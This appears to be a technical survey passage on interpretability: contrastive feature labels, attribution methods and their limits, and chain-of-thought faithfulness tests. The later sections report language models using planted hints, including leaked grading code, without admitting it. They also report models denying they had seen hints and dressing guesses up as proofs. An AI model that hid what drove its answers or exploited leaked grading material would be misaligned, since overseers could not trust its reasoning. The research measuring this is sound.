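Hard negatives can also help when the explainer sees them before it writes a label. *Contrastive Semantic Projection* (Bouanani, Berend and colleagues, 2026) uses them this way for image models. Its example is a neuron that responds to cartons. If many of the pictures that activate the neuron show cats sitting in cartons, an explainer may call it a "cat" neuron. A picture of a cat without a carton, which barely activates the neuron, would correct this.

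Their method takes the images that activate a neuron most strongly and pairs each with the most similar image that activates the neuron less than average. They use the pairs in two places. The first is the prompt, where a vision-language model sees both sets and proposes concepts that are present in the first set and absent from the second. Of 600 labels proposed this way, 529 were distinct, compared with 390 when the model saw only activating images. The labels also matched the activating images better and the contrasting ones worse, but only by 1.0% and 0.6%.

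The other place is the choice among proposed labels. An embedding model turns each image into a list of numbers that represents its content, and the method subtracts what the two images in a pair have in common:

$$v = \phi^+ - \gamma\,\langle \phi^+, \phi^- \rangle\, \phi^-$$

Here *φ<sup>+</sup>* represents the activating image and *φ<sup>−</sup>* the contrasting one, both scaled to length 1. The angle brackets denote their similarity, and *γ* sets how much of the shared content to remove, from 0 (none) to 1 (all). The method averages the results over all pairs, giving more weight to stronger activations, and picks the label whose embedding is closest to this average.

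One feature was most active on pictures that nearly all showed spiders on webs. Other methods labelled it "spider" or "garden spider". The contrasting images included spiders and insects but no webs, and the new method chose "spider web". The fifth most activating image supports that label, since it shows a web with no spider.

Too much contrast can remove the concept itself. Another feature responded to elephants, and the contrasting images showed other animals from the same habitat. Subtracting what the two sets shared removed most of the animal part of the concept, and the method chose "elephant tree", a plant. Setting *γ* to 0.5 gave "African elephant". The same thing happened with medical images of skin. The activating and contrasting images had an average similarity of 0.96, at which full subtraction leaves a vector only 28% as long as the original. The method did worse than the other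 methods until the researchers halved *γ* and added labels that a model had proposed from both sets of images.

The researchers also generated new images from each label and measured how strongly those images activated the neuron. Labels from the new method scored about 14% higher than labels from the method it extends. This advantage disappeared when the researchers measured the correlation between label and activation over real images, where a method that uses the full range of activations scored highest. A label can do well on generated images by naming one thing that reliably activates the neuron, even if it leaves out others.

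### Stricter wording and feedback

Some of the vagueness in labels comes from ordinary English. Ma, Pfrommer and Sojoudi ask the explainer for a label with separate components, so that it can list several things a feature responds to, and then refine the label step by step. *Semantic Regexes* (Boggust, Ren and colleagues, 2025) replaces sentences with a small formal language. It has one term for an exact string, one for all the forms of a word, and one for a category such as colours or musicians. Users can put these terms in sequence, offer alternatives, or restrict them to a context. The label for the "stop" feature would become the exact string "don't" or "can't", followed by the exact string "stop".

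These labels were about as accurate as English ones on the standard scores, and more consistent. Given different samples of passages for the same feature, the explainer produced identical labels 33.6% of the time, compared with 12.2% and 0% for two methods that use English.

Boggust and colleagues also tested whether people could use the labels to find a feature's boundary. They gave 24 AI experts labels for 12 features and asked them to invent three phrases that would activate each feature and one near miss, or hard negative, that would not. They then measured the gap in activation between the best of the three phrases and the near miss. For 9 of the 12 features, people did as well or better with the formal labels than with the English ones. One English label described a feature as a reference to time, "specifically indicating hours in the 'p.m.' format", and a participant took this to mean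 any time in the evening. The formal label specified a time followed by "p.m.", and everyone included the "p.m."

The formal labels could also be too terse. A feature for famous musicians such as Taylor Swift got the label "musician", which wrongly implies that the feature would respond strongly to "guitarist". The study was small, and the researchers chose features that already had accurate labels of both kinds, so it is better evidence of how people read good labels than of how often explainers write them.

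A different approach is to train the explainer on its mistakes. *SAEExplainer* (He, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) first trains a model to write a label directly from the pattern of activations that a feature contributes. *SAEVerbalizer* (Meng, Guo and colleagues, 2026) also labels features this way, which avoids collecting activating passages. *SAEExplainer* then has its model propose several labels for a feature and another model write texts to match each one. The researchers measure the highest activation that each label's texts produce, train the explainer to prefer the best label to a plausible one that did clearly worse, and repeat the process once with the improved explainer.

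The public database Neuronpedia described one feature as coding syntax and web development, but a text written to match that label did not activate the feature. The trained explainer's label named the programming language Dart and some of its libraries, and a matching text produced an activation of 135.5, compared with a maximum of 80.6 in Neuronpedia's records. GPT-5 had labelled another feature as third-person verbs ending in "-s", whereas the trained explainer labelled it as film titles containing the word "Hates". Only the text written to match the trained explainer's label activated that feature.

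### When a label is too narrow

The Dart label also shows the risk in this kind of training. It mentions a particular file and class, so it is too narrow if the feature responds to Dart code in general. The reward would not reflect this. A label gets the maximum score if texts written to match it activate the feature strongly, even if many other texts do too, so "cat" would get the maximum score as a label for the pet neuron.

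Oikarinen and colleagues found this weakness in every score they examined that uses generated inputs. The generator only produces what the label mentions, so the test never includes the dogs. Boggust and colleagues note that detection and fuzzing, by contrast, penalise labels that are too narrow but are lenient towards ones that are slightly too broad. Using one test of each kind is therefore safer than using two of the same kind.

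The results from He et al. partly fit this pattern. On one layer of Google's Gemma 2 9B, their explainer beat the best rival by 6 percentage points at producing text that activates the feature. On a separate score for how well labels capture the activating inputs, it led by only 0.3 points on that layer and trailed by 2 points on another.

How much harm a narrow label does depends on how someone uses it. If an engineer sees that the pet neuron is active and trusts the label "cat" to tell her what the picture shows, she will be wrong two times out of three in the six-picture example. With the label "animal", she would always be right but would learn less. If she instead uses the label to predict whether the neuron will be active, "cat" gives the right answer for a picture of a cat, while "animal" would give the wrong answer for the bear. An engineer who trusted the label "typing mistakes"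 for the code-error feature in Claude 3 Sonnet would misread every activation on a division by zero.

Widening the label does not always help, because the feature itself may be irregular. *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (2025) reports that many features with clear labels often fail to activate on new text that closely resembles their activating examples, and that the problem gets worse as autoencoders get larger. Kim and colleagues describe pairs of features that divide one concept arbitrarily, so that each responds to some mathematical terms and not others. "Mathematics" is then too broad a label for either feature, and a list of the terms would be exact but would explain very little. The low score of such a label is due to the autoencoder, so rewording the label will not fix it.

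### Labels for what a feature does

Some features make little sense until researchers look at their effect on the output. EleutherAI describes one that was active on assorted function words and punctuation marks, in which the explainer found no pattern. But the feature made words like "her", "she" and "herself" more likely to come next, and with a list of these words the explainer could label the feature as one that promotes female pronouns.

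A detection test is a poor way to score such a label, because the scorer would have to work out from each passage whether the model was about to write a pronoun, which means imitating much of the model's computation. Paulo and colleagues found a feature that leads the model to write words associated with reputation, and its detection score was only 0.6, close to what guessing would give.

They propose intervention scoring instead. Researchers let the model continue some prompts normally and then again while they alter the feature's activity. A scoring model reads each continuation and estimates the probability of the label *z*. The score is the average difference

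$$S = \mathbb{E}\left[\log p(z \mid \text{altered text})\right] - \mathbb{E}\left[\log p(z \mid \text{normal text})\right]$$

If changing the feature typically makes the label twice as probable, the score is log 2, or about 0.69. If the model writes about reputation just as often without the change, the score is near zero, even if the label describes the text well.

Input and output labels rule out different behaviour. The input label "active on function words and punctuation" predicts where a feature will be active, while the output label "promotes female pronouns" predicts what the model will write if someone strengthens the feature. Both can be true of the same feature, but only the output label helps an engineer who wants to stop the model from defaulting to female pronouns for nurses. The output label also rests on causal evidence, because the researchers changed the feature and observed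 the result, whereas passages that activate the feature show only what tends to accompany it.

A label that accurately describes what activates a feature may not accurately describe the feature's effect on the output. He et al. tested their explainer at five depths in Gemma 2 9B. Ninety percent of the way through the model, its labels still scored above 80% for describing what activates a feature, but their score for describing the feature's effect on the output was the lowest of the five. An engineer who chose a late feature using a label for what activates it, then strengthened that feature to change the model's behaviour, could easily get an unexpected result.

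## Attributions computed after the fact

Unlike a feature label, an attribution concerns a single output, which it traces to parts of the input. Suppose a program gives loan applicants the score

$$f(a, b) = 3a + b + 2ab$$

where *a* is income and *b* is savings, both measured from a reference applicant who has *a* = 0 and *b* = 0 and so scores 0. An applicant with *a* = 1 and *b* = 1 scores 6, and wants to know how much of this is due to her income and how much to her savings.

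A gradient map shows how sensitive the score is to each input. The gradient for income is the rate at which the score changes if income changes very slightly and savings stay the same. Here it is 3 + 2*b* = 5, and the gradient for savings is 1 + 2*a* = 3. For a photograph, software works backwards through the network, layer by layer, to compute a gradient for every pixel.

A Shapley-style attribution uses a method from game theory for dividing a payoff among players. It starts with the reference applicant, switches one feature at a time to the real applicant's value, and records how much each switch adds to the score. These amounts depend on the order of the switches because of the term 2*ab*, so the method averages them over all orders.

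| Order of switching | Income adds | Savings add |
|---|---|---|
| Income, then savings | 3 | 3 |
| Savings, then income | 5 | 1 |
| Average | 4 | 2 |

The attributions of 4 and 2 add up to 6, the difference between the applicant's score and the reference score. Methods with this property are called complete. Ten features can be switched in more than 3.6 million orders, so SHAP, the best-known method of this kind, usually has to estimate the average over those orders. Integrated gradients, another complete method, adds up the gradients along a straight line from the reference applicant to the real one and also gives 4 and 2 here.

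The two sets of numbers measure different things. The 5 is the predicted effect of a small rise in income, while the 4 is income's share of the gap between two applicants. It is less obvious what either number rules out.

### Other classes

An image classifier computes a score for every class, so researchers can make an attribution map for any class, including classes it did not predict. DFKI, the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence, calls explanations class-discriminative if they differ between classes. For example, the map for "car" should highlight different regions from the map for "dog". To measure class discriminativeness, researchers make maps of the same picture for two classes, such as the most and least likely, and calculate how similar the maps are.

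Some popular methods do very badly on this measure. In *When Explanations Lie*, Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2019) used a version of layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) to compute maps of one picture for the classes "Persian cat" and "King Charles Spaniel". The two maps looked the same, and they differed by 0.000371 after rescaling. Neither map could help explain why the classifier scored one class above the other.

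This happens because this version of LRP passes on only positive contributions at each layer as it works back from the class to the pixels. Each step amounts to multiplying by a matrix with no negative entries, and repeating such multiplications makes different starting distributions of relevance more alike. Suppose all the relevance for "cat" starts in the left half of a network and all the relevance for "dog" starts in the right half, and each layer gives each half twice its own relevance plus the other half's. Over three layers, the left half's share for "cat" falls from 100% to 67%, 56% and 52%, while its share for "dog" rises from 0% to 33%, 44% and 48%. After enough layers, the choice of class affects little more than the overall strength of the map.

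Sixt and colleagues tested eight methods that modify the gradient as it passes back through the network, and found that the maps from seven of them did not depend on the network's later layers. The exception was DeepLIFT, which lets positive and negative contributions influence each other. This could matter in medicine, where researchers have used one of the seven, a version of LRP, to look for evidence of Alzheimer's disease in brain scans. A doctor would want to know why a program classified a scan as showing Alzheimer's rather than as healthy.

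Attribution maps that differ between classes are not necessarily good, since maps of random noise would differ too. Faithful maps can also overlap, as they should for a crow and a magpie if the classifier uses the beak to recognise both. The reader then has to work out what made the classifier choose one bird over the other.

### Why this output rather than that one

A contrastive attribution calculates the difference directly. Yin and Neubig (2022), in *Interpreting Language Models with Contrastive Explanations*, give the example of GPT-2 completing "Can you stop the dog from" with "barking". Ordinary attributions usually put the most weight on the last word, "from". That helps explain why the next word ends in "-ing", but not why it is "barking" rather than "crying". Yin and Neubig therefore choose a foil, the word to compare with, and take the gradient of the difference between the model's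 scores for the two words:

$$g^*(x_i) = \nabla_{x_i}\big(q(y_t \mid x) - q(y_f \mid x)\big)$$

Here *x<sub>i</sub>* is one word of the input *x*, *y<sub>t</sub>* is the word the model predicted, *y<sub>f</sub>* is the foil, and *q* is the model's score for a word. Anything that favours the predicted word and the foil equally cancels out. For illustration, if "from" contributes 5 to both "barking" and "crying", its contrastive score is 0. If "dog" contributes 2 to "barking" and 0.5 to "crying", its score is 1.5. In Yin and Neubig's example, "dog" favours "barking" over "crying", and "stop" favours "barking" over "walking".

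They tested the method on sentences in which one word grammatically determines another. In "Many teenagers were helping themselves", for instance, "teenagers" requires "themselves" rather than "herself". Across 12 constructions and two language models, contrastive attributions were generally better at identifying the determining word, while ordinary ones did not always beat random scores. The advantage tended to be larger when that word was further from the predicted one. But the test assumes that the model relies on the word a grammarian would choose, so it is closer to a test of plausibility than of faithfulness. If a model predicted "themselves" for some other reason, a faithful attribution would score badly.

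Jacovi, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021), in *Contrastive Explanations for Model Interpretability*, make the comparison inside the network. One of their examples is a classifier that reads a biography and predicts the person's occupation. Its last layer scores each class by multiplying its internal representation of the text, a list of numbers *h*, by a list of weights for that class. To ask why it chose "dentist" rather than "surgeon", they subtract the weights for "surgeon" from those for "dentist" to get a direction *u*, and keep only the part of *h* that lies along it:

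$$C(h) = \frac{u u^{T}}{u^{T} u}\, h$$

The rest of *h* supports both occupations equally, so it cannot affect which one scores higher. The researchers then remove a word or concept from the input and measure how much the chosen class's share of the two classes' combined probability falls.

They used this measure on a model that reads two sentences and decides whether the first implies the second (entailment), contradicts it, or does neither (neutral). Earlier work had shown that such models tend to predict entailment when all the main words of the second sentence also appear in the first. Removing information about this overlap reduced entailment's share by 0.433 against neutral, but by only 0.006 against contradiction. The dataset has a similar pattern, since 29.6% of its examples with full overlap are contradictions and only 6.7% are neutral. Overlap therefore helps explain why the model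 chose entailment over neutral, but does little to explain why it chose entailment over contradiction. An ordinary attribution would hide this difference by giving overlap a single score. The removal method erases only information that a linear classifier could detect, so the near-zero result does not show that earlier layers did not use overlap.

### Other models

An attribution should also depend on which model it is explaining. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tested this by replacing the weights of trained image classifiers with random numbers, starting with the layer nearest the output and working back towards the input. At each step they compared the new saliency map with the original. In a second test, they trained networks on shuffled labels, so the networks had to memorise the answers and could learn nothing general about what each class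 looks like.

The plain gradient map changed substantially in both tests, as did GradCAM, a coarser map computed from the network's last convolutional layer. But maps from Guided Backprop and Guided GradCAM barely changed when the weights were scrambled. Guided Backprop sets negative gradients to zero as they pass back through the network, and Guided GradCAM combines it with GradCAM. Their maps resembled the output of an edge detector, a program that traces outlines in a picture without using a trained model. The integrated gradients map of a bird still looked like the bird after several blocks of layers had become random, but its pattern of positive and negative scores no longer matched the original.

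A later re-test, *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021), found that every method it tried that leaves the gradients unmodified is sensitive to scrambled weights. Zheng, Sang and Xu (2025), in *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective*, propose an explanation for why some other methods are insensitive. A neuron in these networks is active only if its weights point broadly in the same direction as its input. These methods filter out negative terms, which leaves a sum of such weights whose average direction is close to that of the input. Zheng and colleagues prove that the map is approximately the input image for a random network with one hidden layer and enough neurons. The sharp outlines that make these maps convincing can therefore come from the image rather than from anything the network learned.

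Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, dispute the test, arguing that its result depends on the pictures. If a picture contains only a handwritten digit, the correct map highlights the digit, and a random network's map may well do the same. They paired two objects in each picture, such as an espresso and a baboon, and trained a network to name the one that belonged to a particular group. Guided Backprop highlighted only the espresso for the trained network but both objects for a random one, so it passed the test. The plain gradient also passed, so the test gave no reason to prefer either method.

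*Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (Binder, Weber and colleagues, 2022) identifies a fault in how the randomisation test is scored. The test gives better scores when the maps before and after scrambling are less similar, and two maps of pure noise have very low similarity. Binder and colleagues also argue that a faithful map should partly survive when only the upper layers are scrambled. If the lower layers do not respond to the smooth surface of a lake, no later layer can use it, and the lake should stay blank in both maps. Guided Backprop did much better than the plain gradient on a different test, which blurs the highlighted regions and checks whether the output changes. They conclude that researchers should not rank methods by the randomisation test alone.

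*A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2024) proposes two fixes. The first averages over several samples to reduce the effect of noise, and the second replaces the similarity score with a measure of how much more complex the explanation becomes after the whole network is randomised.

These objections weaken the test as a way of ranking methods, but they do not justify a map that is the same for a cat and a spaniel. Binder's argument explains why a lake might stay blank after scrambling, but not how a map that is independent of the last layer could show why the network chose one class over another.

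Passing the test also rules out only random networks. Two trained models can be equally accurate and still rely on different features, especially if the features are nearly duplicates, such as income before and after tax. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that no ranking of such features can be at once faithful, stable and complete, meaning that it orders every pair. If one model relies on income before tax and the other on income after tax, a faithful ranking must differ between them. A ranking that stays the same must be wrong about one of the models or leave the two features unordered.

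### Other hypotheses about the same model

People often use attributions to work out what a model would do if the input changed. A rejected loan applicant might take a positive attribution for savings to mean that saving more would help. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that attributions that are both complete and linear generally cannot support this inference. Linearity means that when a model adds up separate contributions from its features, each feature gets the attribution it would get by itself. SHAP and integrated gradients have both properties.

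The reason is easiest to see with one feature, where completeness requires the attribution to equal the model's output minus its output for the reference input. The table shows four possible models that score applicants on savings alone. The reference applicant has no savings, and all four models give 10 points to an applicant with £10,000.

| How the score depends on savings | Attribution to savings | Effect of saving another £1,000 |
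|---|---|---|
| Starts at 0 and rises 1 point per £1,000 | 10 | +1 |
| Starts at 0, rises 3 points per £1,000 up to £5,000, then falls 1 point per £1,000 | 10 | −1 |
| Starts at 0, rises 2 points per £1,000 up to £5,000, then stays level | 10 | 0 |
| Starts at 10, falls 1 point per £1,000 up to £5,000, then rises 1 point per £1,000 | 0 | +1 |

The first three models have the same attribution, but saving more would help in one, hurt in another and make no difference in the third. The first and last models behave identically for anyone with more than £5,000, yet their attributions are 10 and 0. So an attribution of zero does not show that a feature has no effect. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of cancer trials that inferred from attributions of zero that some rules for admitting patients had no effect.

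The theorem extends this to models with many features, under two assumptions. The first is that the feature can vary continuously around the input in question, and that the reference inputs include some values outside that neighbourhood. The second is that the class of possible models is rich enough to combine any local behaviour of interest with simple straight-line behaviour elsewhere. Ordinary neural networks are rich enough, but linear models are not. For any two local behaviours, such as rising and falling, there are then two models that show them and receive exactly the same attribution. Suppose someone uses the attribution to decide between "rising" and "falling". Let Spec be the worst-case probability of a correct answer when the truth is "rising", and Sens the same when it is "falling". Then

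$$\text{Spec} \le 1 - \text{Sens}$$

Tossing a coin gives 0.5 for both, and always answering "rising" gives 1 and 0. No way of reading the attribution can do better than these guesses.

These may be worst-case models that training rarely produces, so Bilodeau and colleagues also consider a simple family of curves, *ax<sup>n</sup>* − *x*, with *a* drawn at random from a bell curve. Under mild conditions on the reference inputs, the sign of the attribution is wrong more than a quarter of the time. They then trained networks on eight standard datasets and tested whether attributions could show if raising a feature would increase the output, and if the output was unusually sensitive to that feature. SHAP and integrated gradients performed close to chance in almost every case. Plain gradients and two other local methods sometimes did much better on tabular data, but no method did much better than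 chance on images.

The theorem does not apply to the plain gradient, which is not complete (in the first loan example, 5 and 3 do not add up to 6). The gradient is right about small enough changes but can be wrong about larger ones. Complete attributions are still correct answers to a narrower question. In the first three models, savings explain why the applicant scored 10 rather than the reference applicant's 0. But it is a mistake to treat this as an answer about a different contrast class, the same applicant with slightly more or less money.

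Another option is to run the model on many edited inputs. If its output can change by at most *L* for each unit of change in a feature, then *n* random checks over a range *δ* will detect an effect of size *ε* with probability

$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{2\varepsilon}{L\delta}\right)^n$$

With *L* = 1, *δ* = 5% and *ε* = 1%, five checks detect the effect 92% of the time. The number of checks needed grows exponentially with the number of features that vary together, and Bilodeau and colleagues estimate that ten features would require roughly 20,000.

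### Predicting a hidden rule

Gradient attributions can still help people predict a model's behaviour when other information is scarce. In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) trained 720 copies of a small language model to make yes-or-no decisions by hidden rules. Each model received ten named fields, such as the details of a car for sale, and its rule depended on one to four of them. Some models were trained to explain their rule correctly, some were trained to give a confident explanation that cited only irrelevant fields, and the rest were not trained to explain their decisions.

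For each model, GPT-5.1 read ten inputs with the model's decisions and proposed a rule, and GPT-4.1 applied it to 90 further inputs. In some runs GPT-5.1 also received an attribution for each of the ten inputs. Zhong and colleagues made these attributions contrastive by taking the gradient of the difference between the model's scores for "yes" and "no". They also tried relevance patching (RelP), a related method. The table shows the percentage of decisions predicted correctly.

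| Information used | No explanation training | Correct explanations | Misleading explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten examples | 75.0 | 73.0 | 75.0 |
| Examples and gradient | 77.9 | 75.8 | 77.6 |
| Examples and RelP | 79.7 | 79.4 | 78.7 |
| Examples and the model's explanation | 76.4 | 81.8 | 73.1 |
| Examples and the knowledge that the rule is a decision tree | 77.1 | 76.3 | 78.5 |

With no explanation training, the gradient added 2.9 percentage points to accuracy and RelP added 4.7. When the models' explanations were misleading, the gains were 2.6 and 3.7 points. When the explanations were correct, reading them worked better than either attribution. The gains are modest given that each accuracy has a margin of error of about two points, but they were larger with fewer examples. With three examples, RelP's advantage was about ten points in both the untrained and the misleading groups.

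The last row of the table suggests another reason for caution. It shows the results of a simple program that received no attributions, but searched for decision trees that fitted the ten examples and let them vote. The program did almost as well as the gradient in the first group and slightly better in the misleading one, so knowing the form of the rule helped about as much as having a gradient map. But an auditor of a real model would seldom know the form of its rules, and those rules are unlikely to be so tidy.

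Other tools that look inside the model, including sparse autoencoders and circuit tracing, gave no reliable benefit. To find out why, Zhong and colleagues analysed the scores that several tools gave to five of the fields in 80 of the models. Whether a field belonged to the hidden rule explained 56% of the variation in RelP's scores and 19% in the gradient's, but no more than about 2% in the other tools' scores. For the logit lens, which shows the words each layer's activations favour, 47% of the variation depended on which field was being scored. Such scores would be much the same whatever rule the model had learned, so they could not discriminate between rules.

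Even the successful attributions excluded only some of the rival rules. For the most complicated rules, which used four fields, RelP raised the score for naming the right fields from 34.0% to 56.7%, but raised accuracy on new decisions only from 57.2% to 60.8%. Such a rule can have 15 branching points, and knowing which fields matter is not enough to tell where each one splits. An auditor could learn from the map that a model's decision depends on the risk estimate and still not know whether the answer changes at 50 or 70.

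## Chain-of-thought rationales

A chain of thought can include the cut-off that an attribution leaves out. A model that rejects a loan application might write, "The risk estimate is 62, which is above the limit of 50, so I will decline." If this rationale is faithful, the model should accept a similar applicant with an estimate of 45. A rival explanation is that something else, such as the applicant's postcode, determined the answer and the model wrote the rationale to fit it. If so, the model would also reject the applicant with 45 and give some other reason.

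The text could be the same in either case, so reading it does not discriminate between the two explanations. Researchers need cases in which they already know that something other than the stated reasoning changed the answer, and they usually create these by planting a cue.

### The hint test

Turpin and colleagues introduced this method in 2023, in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. As Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, recounts, they added misleading features to prompts, such as a suggested answer from a supposed expert. The features changed the models' answers, but the rationales did not mention them. Later versions of the test usually have four steps:

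1. Researchers ask a model a multiple-choice question and record its answer, say C.
2. They ask again with a hint that points to another option, such as "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is B."
3. They keep the case only if the model now answers B.
4. They check whether the rationale mentions the hint, usually by asking another language model to judge.

The faithfulness rate is then

$$\text{rate} = \frac{\text{influenced cases in which the rationale mentions the hint}}{\text{all influenced cases}}$$

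The two prompts differ only in the hint, much like the pairs of cases that Lipton's difference condition requires. So the evidence that the hint mattered does not depend on anything the model wrote.

That evidence can still be wrong, because models sometimes change their answers without a hint. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, reran the test on thirty models in July 2026 and sampled five unhinted answers to each question that a model had got wrong. On about 41% of these questions, at least one of the five was right. A model that gives the right answer after a hint points to it may therefore have solved the problem on its own.

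Chen and colleagues (2025) used six hints that later studies have copied. Three are a user's opinion about the answer, a scripted earlier reply in which the model seems to have already chosen the hinted option, and a black square beside the correct option in a set of worked examples. The other three put the answer in the question's metadata, in what looks like leaked grading code, or in a message saying that the model has gained unauthorised access to it. Redwood Research found that when the hints were wrong, Claude Sonnet 4.5 followed the grading code far more often than any other hint and hardly ever followed the user's opinion.

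### Results from 2025 and 2026

Chen and colleagues reported that Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hints that had changed its answers only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time. *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) describes earlier findings that reasoning models sometimes even denied seeing any hints in a question while using one to answer it.

In *Lie to Me*, Young tested 12 open-weight models on 498 questions. As judged by Claude Sonnet 4, acknowledgement rates ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. A keyword search found acknowledgements in about 87.5% of the models' reasoning but only about 28.6% of their final answers, so someone who sees only the answers would miss most of them.

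Anthropic had described the test as uninformative for its newer models because they rarely used the hints, but Redwood Research found that every Claude model it tested still followed some of them. The newest GPT-5.6 models followed wrong hints more often than most models but rarely mentioned them. The developers of the newest closed models release only a summary of the reasoning, however, so the summary could have omitted a mention of the hint.

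All thirty models acknowledged wrong hints more often than right ones, with a median gap of 34 percentage points. The gap shrank to 19 points when the researchers dropped questions that a model could sometimes answer unaided, but it did not disappear for any model. One possible reason is that a right answer has a sound argument behind it, so a model can justify it without citing the hint more easily than it can justify a wrong answer. If so, models acknowledge hints least often when their rationales look most convincing.

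Rationalisation also happens without planted hints. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild* (2025) estimates its rate at 13% for GPT-4o-mini, 7% for Claude Haiku 3.5 and 0.04% for Claude Sonnet 3.7 with extended thinking. It also describes models using subtly illogical steps to make a guess at a hard mathematics problem look like a proof. The hint test cannot estimate how often this happens in ordinary use, because it counts only answers that a hint has changed.

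### What mention and silence show

Suppose a reader wants to tell from one rationale whether a hint influenced the answer. The reader needs to know how often rationales mention the hint when it influenced the answer, and how often they mention it when it did not. In this hypothetical example, the rates are 25% and 1%.

| | Mentions the hint | Is silent |
|---|---|---|
| Influenced rationales | 25% | 75% |
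| Uninfluenced rationales | 1% | 99% |
| Effect on the odds of influence | × 25 | × 0.76 |

If the probability of influence is 50% to begin with, a mention raises it to 96%, but silence lowers it only to 43%, so a reader who finds no mention learns very little. Good's weight of evidence is 3.2 in favour of influence for a mention and about 0.28 against it for silence.

The absence of a mention is informative only when influenced rationales nearly always mention the hint. If uninfluenced rationales still mention it 1% of the time, influenced ones would have to mention it about 95% of the time for its absence to lower the probability of influence from 50% to 5%.

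The hint test measures only one of the two rates, because step 3 discards the cases in which the hint did not change the answer. Those cases would show how often a model mentions a hint it does not follow. A model might well write, "The professor suggests B, but the calculation gives C." Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a model mentions the hint in 97% of influenced cases and 90% of uninfluenced ones. It would score very well on the test, but a mention would raise the probability of influence only from 50% to 52%. Not mentioning the hint would be stronger evidence, since it would lower the probability to 23%. A high score therefore does not show that mentions discriminate between influenced and uninfluenced answers.

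### Three classifiers and the same rationales

These calculations also assume that people agree on what counts as a mention. Young (2026) tested this in *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* by applying three classifiers to 10,276 rationales from the same 12 models, all from cases in which the answer had switched to the hinted option. The first classifier searched for 38 text patterns, such as "the professor suggested", and classified 74.4% of the rationales as faithful. The second used the same patterns, then had three language models vote on the rationales the patterns missed, and classified 82.6% as faithful. The third, Claude Sonnet 4, judged whether the hint had served as a reason for the answer, and classified 69.7% as faithful.

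Most of the disagreement between the voting pipeline and Claude Sonnet 4 concerned two kinds of hint.

| Hint | Faithful according to the pipeline | Faithful according to Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Someone's opinion | 97.3% | 53.9% |
| The model's supposed earlier answer | 68.6% | 35.5% |
| Metadata | 60.4% | 69.9% |
| Unauthorised access | 88.4% | 79.4% |
| Grading code | 80.6% | 77.7% |

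For opinions, the pipeline alone accepted 883 rationales and Claude Sonnet 4 alone accepted two. Random mistakes would not be so one-sided. In a typical case given by Young, a model writes that the professor suggested B, analyses the chemistry, and adds that it also arrives at B. The pipeline accepts this rationale because it mentions the professor, but Claude Sonnet 4 rejects it because it presents the professor's view as incidental.

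Young considers both readings defensible, since one measures whether the rationale mentions the hint and the other whether it presents the answer as depending on the hint. The second, stricter reading is better for someone who wants to know what the model would have done without the hint. A rationale that says "I also arrive at B" mentions the hint but misdescribes its role, because it implies that the model would have chosen B without the professor, when it actually chose something else.

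Claude Sonnet 4 was too generous in other cases. When one model wrote that D seemed most consistent with "the expected format", Claude Sonnet 4 took this as a reference to the answer in the metadata. But the model could have said the same of any of the four options, so the phrase is weak evidence that the metadata determined its answer.

The choice of classifier also changed the models' rankings. Alibaba's Qwen3.5-27B ranked first under the pipeline, with 98.9%, but seventh under Claude Sonnet 4, with 68.3%. OLMo-3.1-32B, from the research institute AI2, ranked ninth under the pipeline and third under Sonnet. DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale was in the top two under both classifiers, and Seed-1.6-Flash was last under both. Young had no human labels, so the study shows that the classifiers disagree but not which is most accurate.

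Two judges with the same instructions can disagree. In one of Redwood Research's examples, DeepSeek-R1 worked through a question of contract law but also wrote that the metadata gave the answer as B, "so I should align with that". Claude 3 Opus judged that the rationale relied on the metadata, while Claude Opus 4.8 judged that the legal analysis would have led to B anyway. Across all of DeepSeek-R1's rationales, Claude 3 Opus gave a much lower faithfulness rate than Claude Opus 4.8, close to the 39% that Chen and colleagues had published. Some of the apparent difference between studies may therefore come from the judges rather than the models being judged.

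### Can a rationale omit the hint and still be faithful?

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object to the test itself because a model's computation is spread over many components and a short text has to leave most of it out. A rationale that omits the hint may therefore be incomplete without being unfaithful. They first reproduced the usual result on three small models, where the test classified at least 80% of influenced rationales as unfaithful. They then looked for signs that these rationales mattered to the answer.

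Part of their evidence comes from tests that corrupt the reasoning, such as replacing the whole rationale with an ellipsis, which changed the answer in up to 60% of the supposedly unfaithful cases for one model and hint. They also sampled 128 responses to each question and estimated the chance that at least one of *k* responses would mention the hint. For a question with *n* influenced responses, of which *c* mention it, this is

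$$\text{faithful@}k = 1 - \binom{n-c}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k}$$

With the professor hint, Google's Gemma-3-4B reached almost 0.9 at *k* = 16. The other two models stayed below 0.5, and extra samples made little difference with the metadata and black-square hints. Zaman and Srivastava take the rise as a sign that the models often leave out the hint for lack of space. They argue that if models were only occasionally faithful, the curves for different hints would have risen similarly.

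This argument is weak because the formula's value can never fall as *k* grows, so any occasional behaviour would produce a rise. If each response had a 13% chance of mentioning the hint, 16 responses would include a mention about 90% of the time. With a chance of 0.1%, the figure would be only 1.6%, and the curve would look flat. The curves for different hints could therefore differ simply because models mention some hints more often than others. In the 13% case, someone who reads a single response would still find no mention 87% of the time.

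The judge is also unreliable on individual rationales. Only 36% of the mentions it reported were real, and it found only 31% of the real ones. These errors nearly cancel in an overall rate, because the judge reports about 86 mentions for every 100 that exist. Zaman and Srivastava repeated the tests that alter the reasoning, using only rationales that contained none of the hint's words, and their findings held. Repeated sampling is more vulnerable to the judge's errors, because each extra response gives the judge another chance to report a mention that isn't there.

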